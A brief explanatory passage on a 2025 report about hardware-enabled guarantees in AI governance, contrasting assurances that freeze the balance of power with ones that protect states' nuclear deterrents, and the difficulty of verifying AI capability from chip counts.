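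*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of assurance that hardware-enabled guarantees might provide. One would keep AI development from greatly changing the balance of power among major states. The other would allow the balance to change but keep a state's AI from threatening other states' independence, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leading state would find the second kind easier to accept, since it could keep growing richer and more capable. The second kind is also closer to deterrence by mutual vulnerability, because weaker states could still retaliate.

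The second kind is much harder to check. Inspectors can count chips and limit how many work together, but they can't tell from a chip count whether a model can find submarines. Better training methods can also get more ability out of the same chips, so a fixed limit would slowly become less effective. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, verification keeps the peace only if secret progress is likely enough to be caught. Delaney thinks that if states aren't confident it would be caught, each will feel pressure to break an agreement before the other does.
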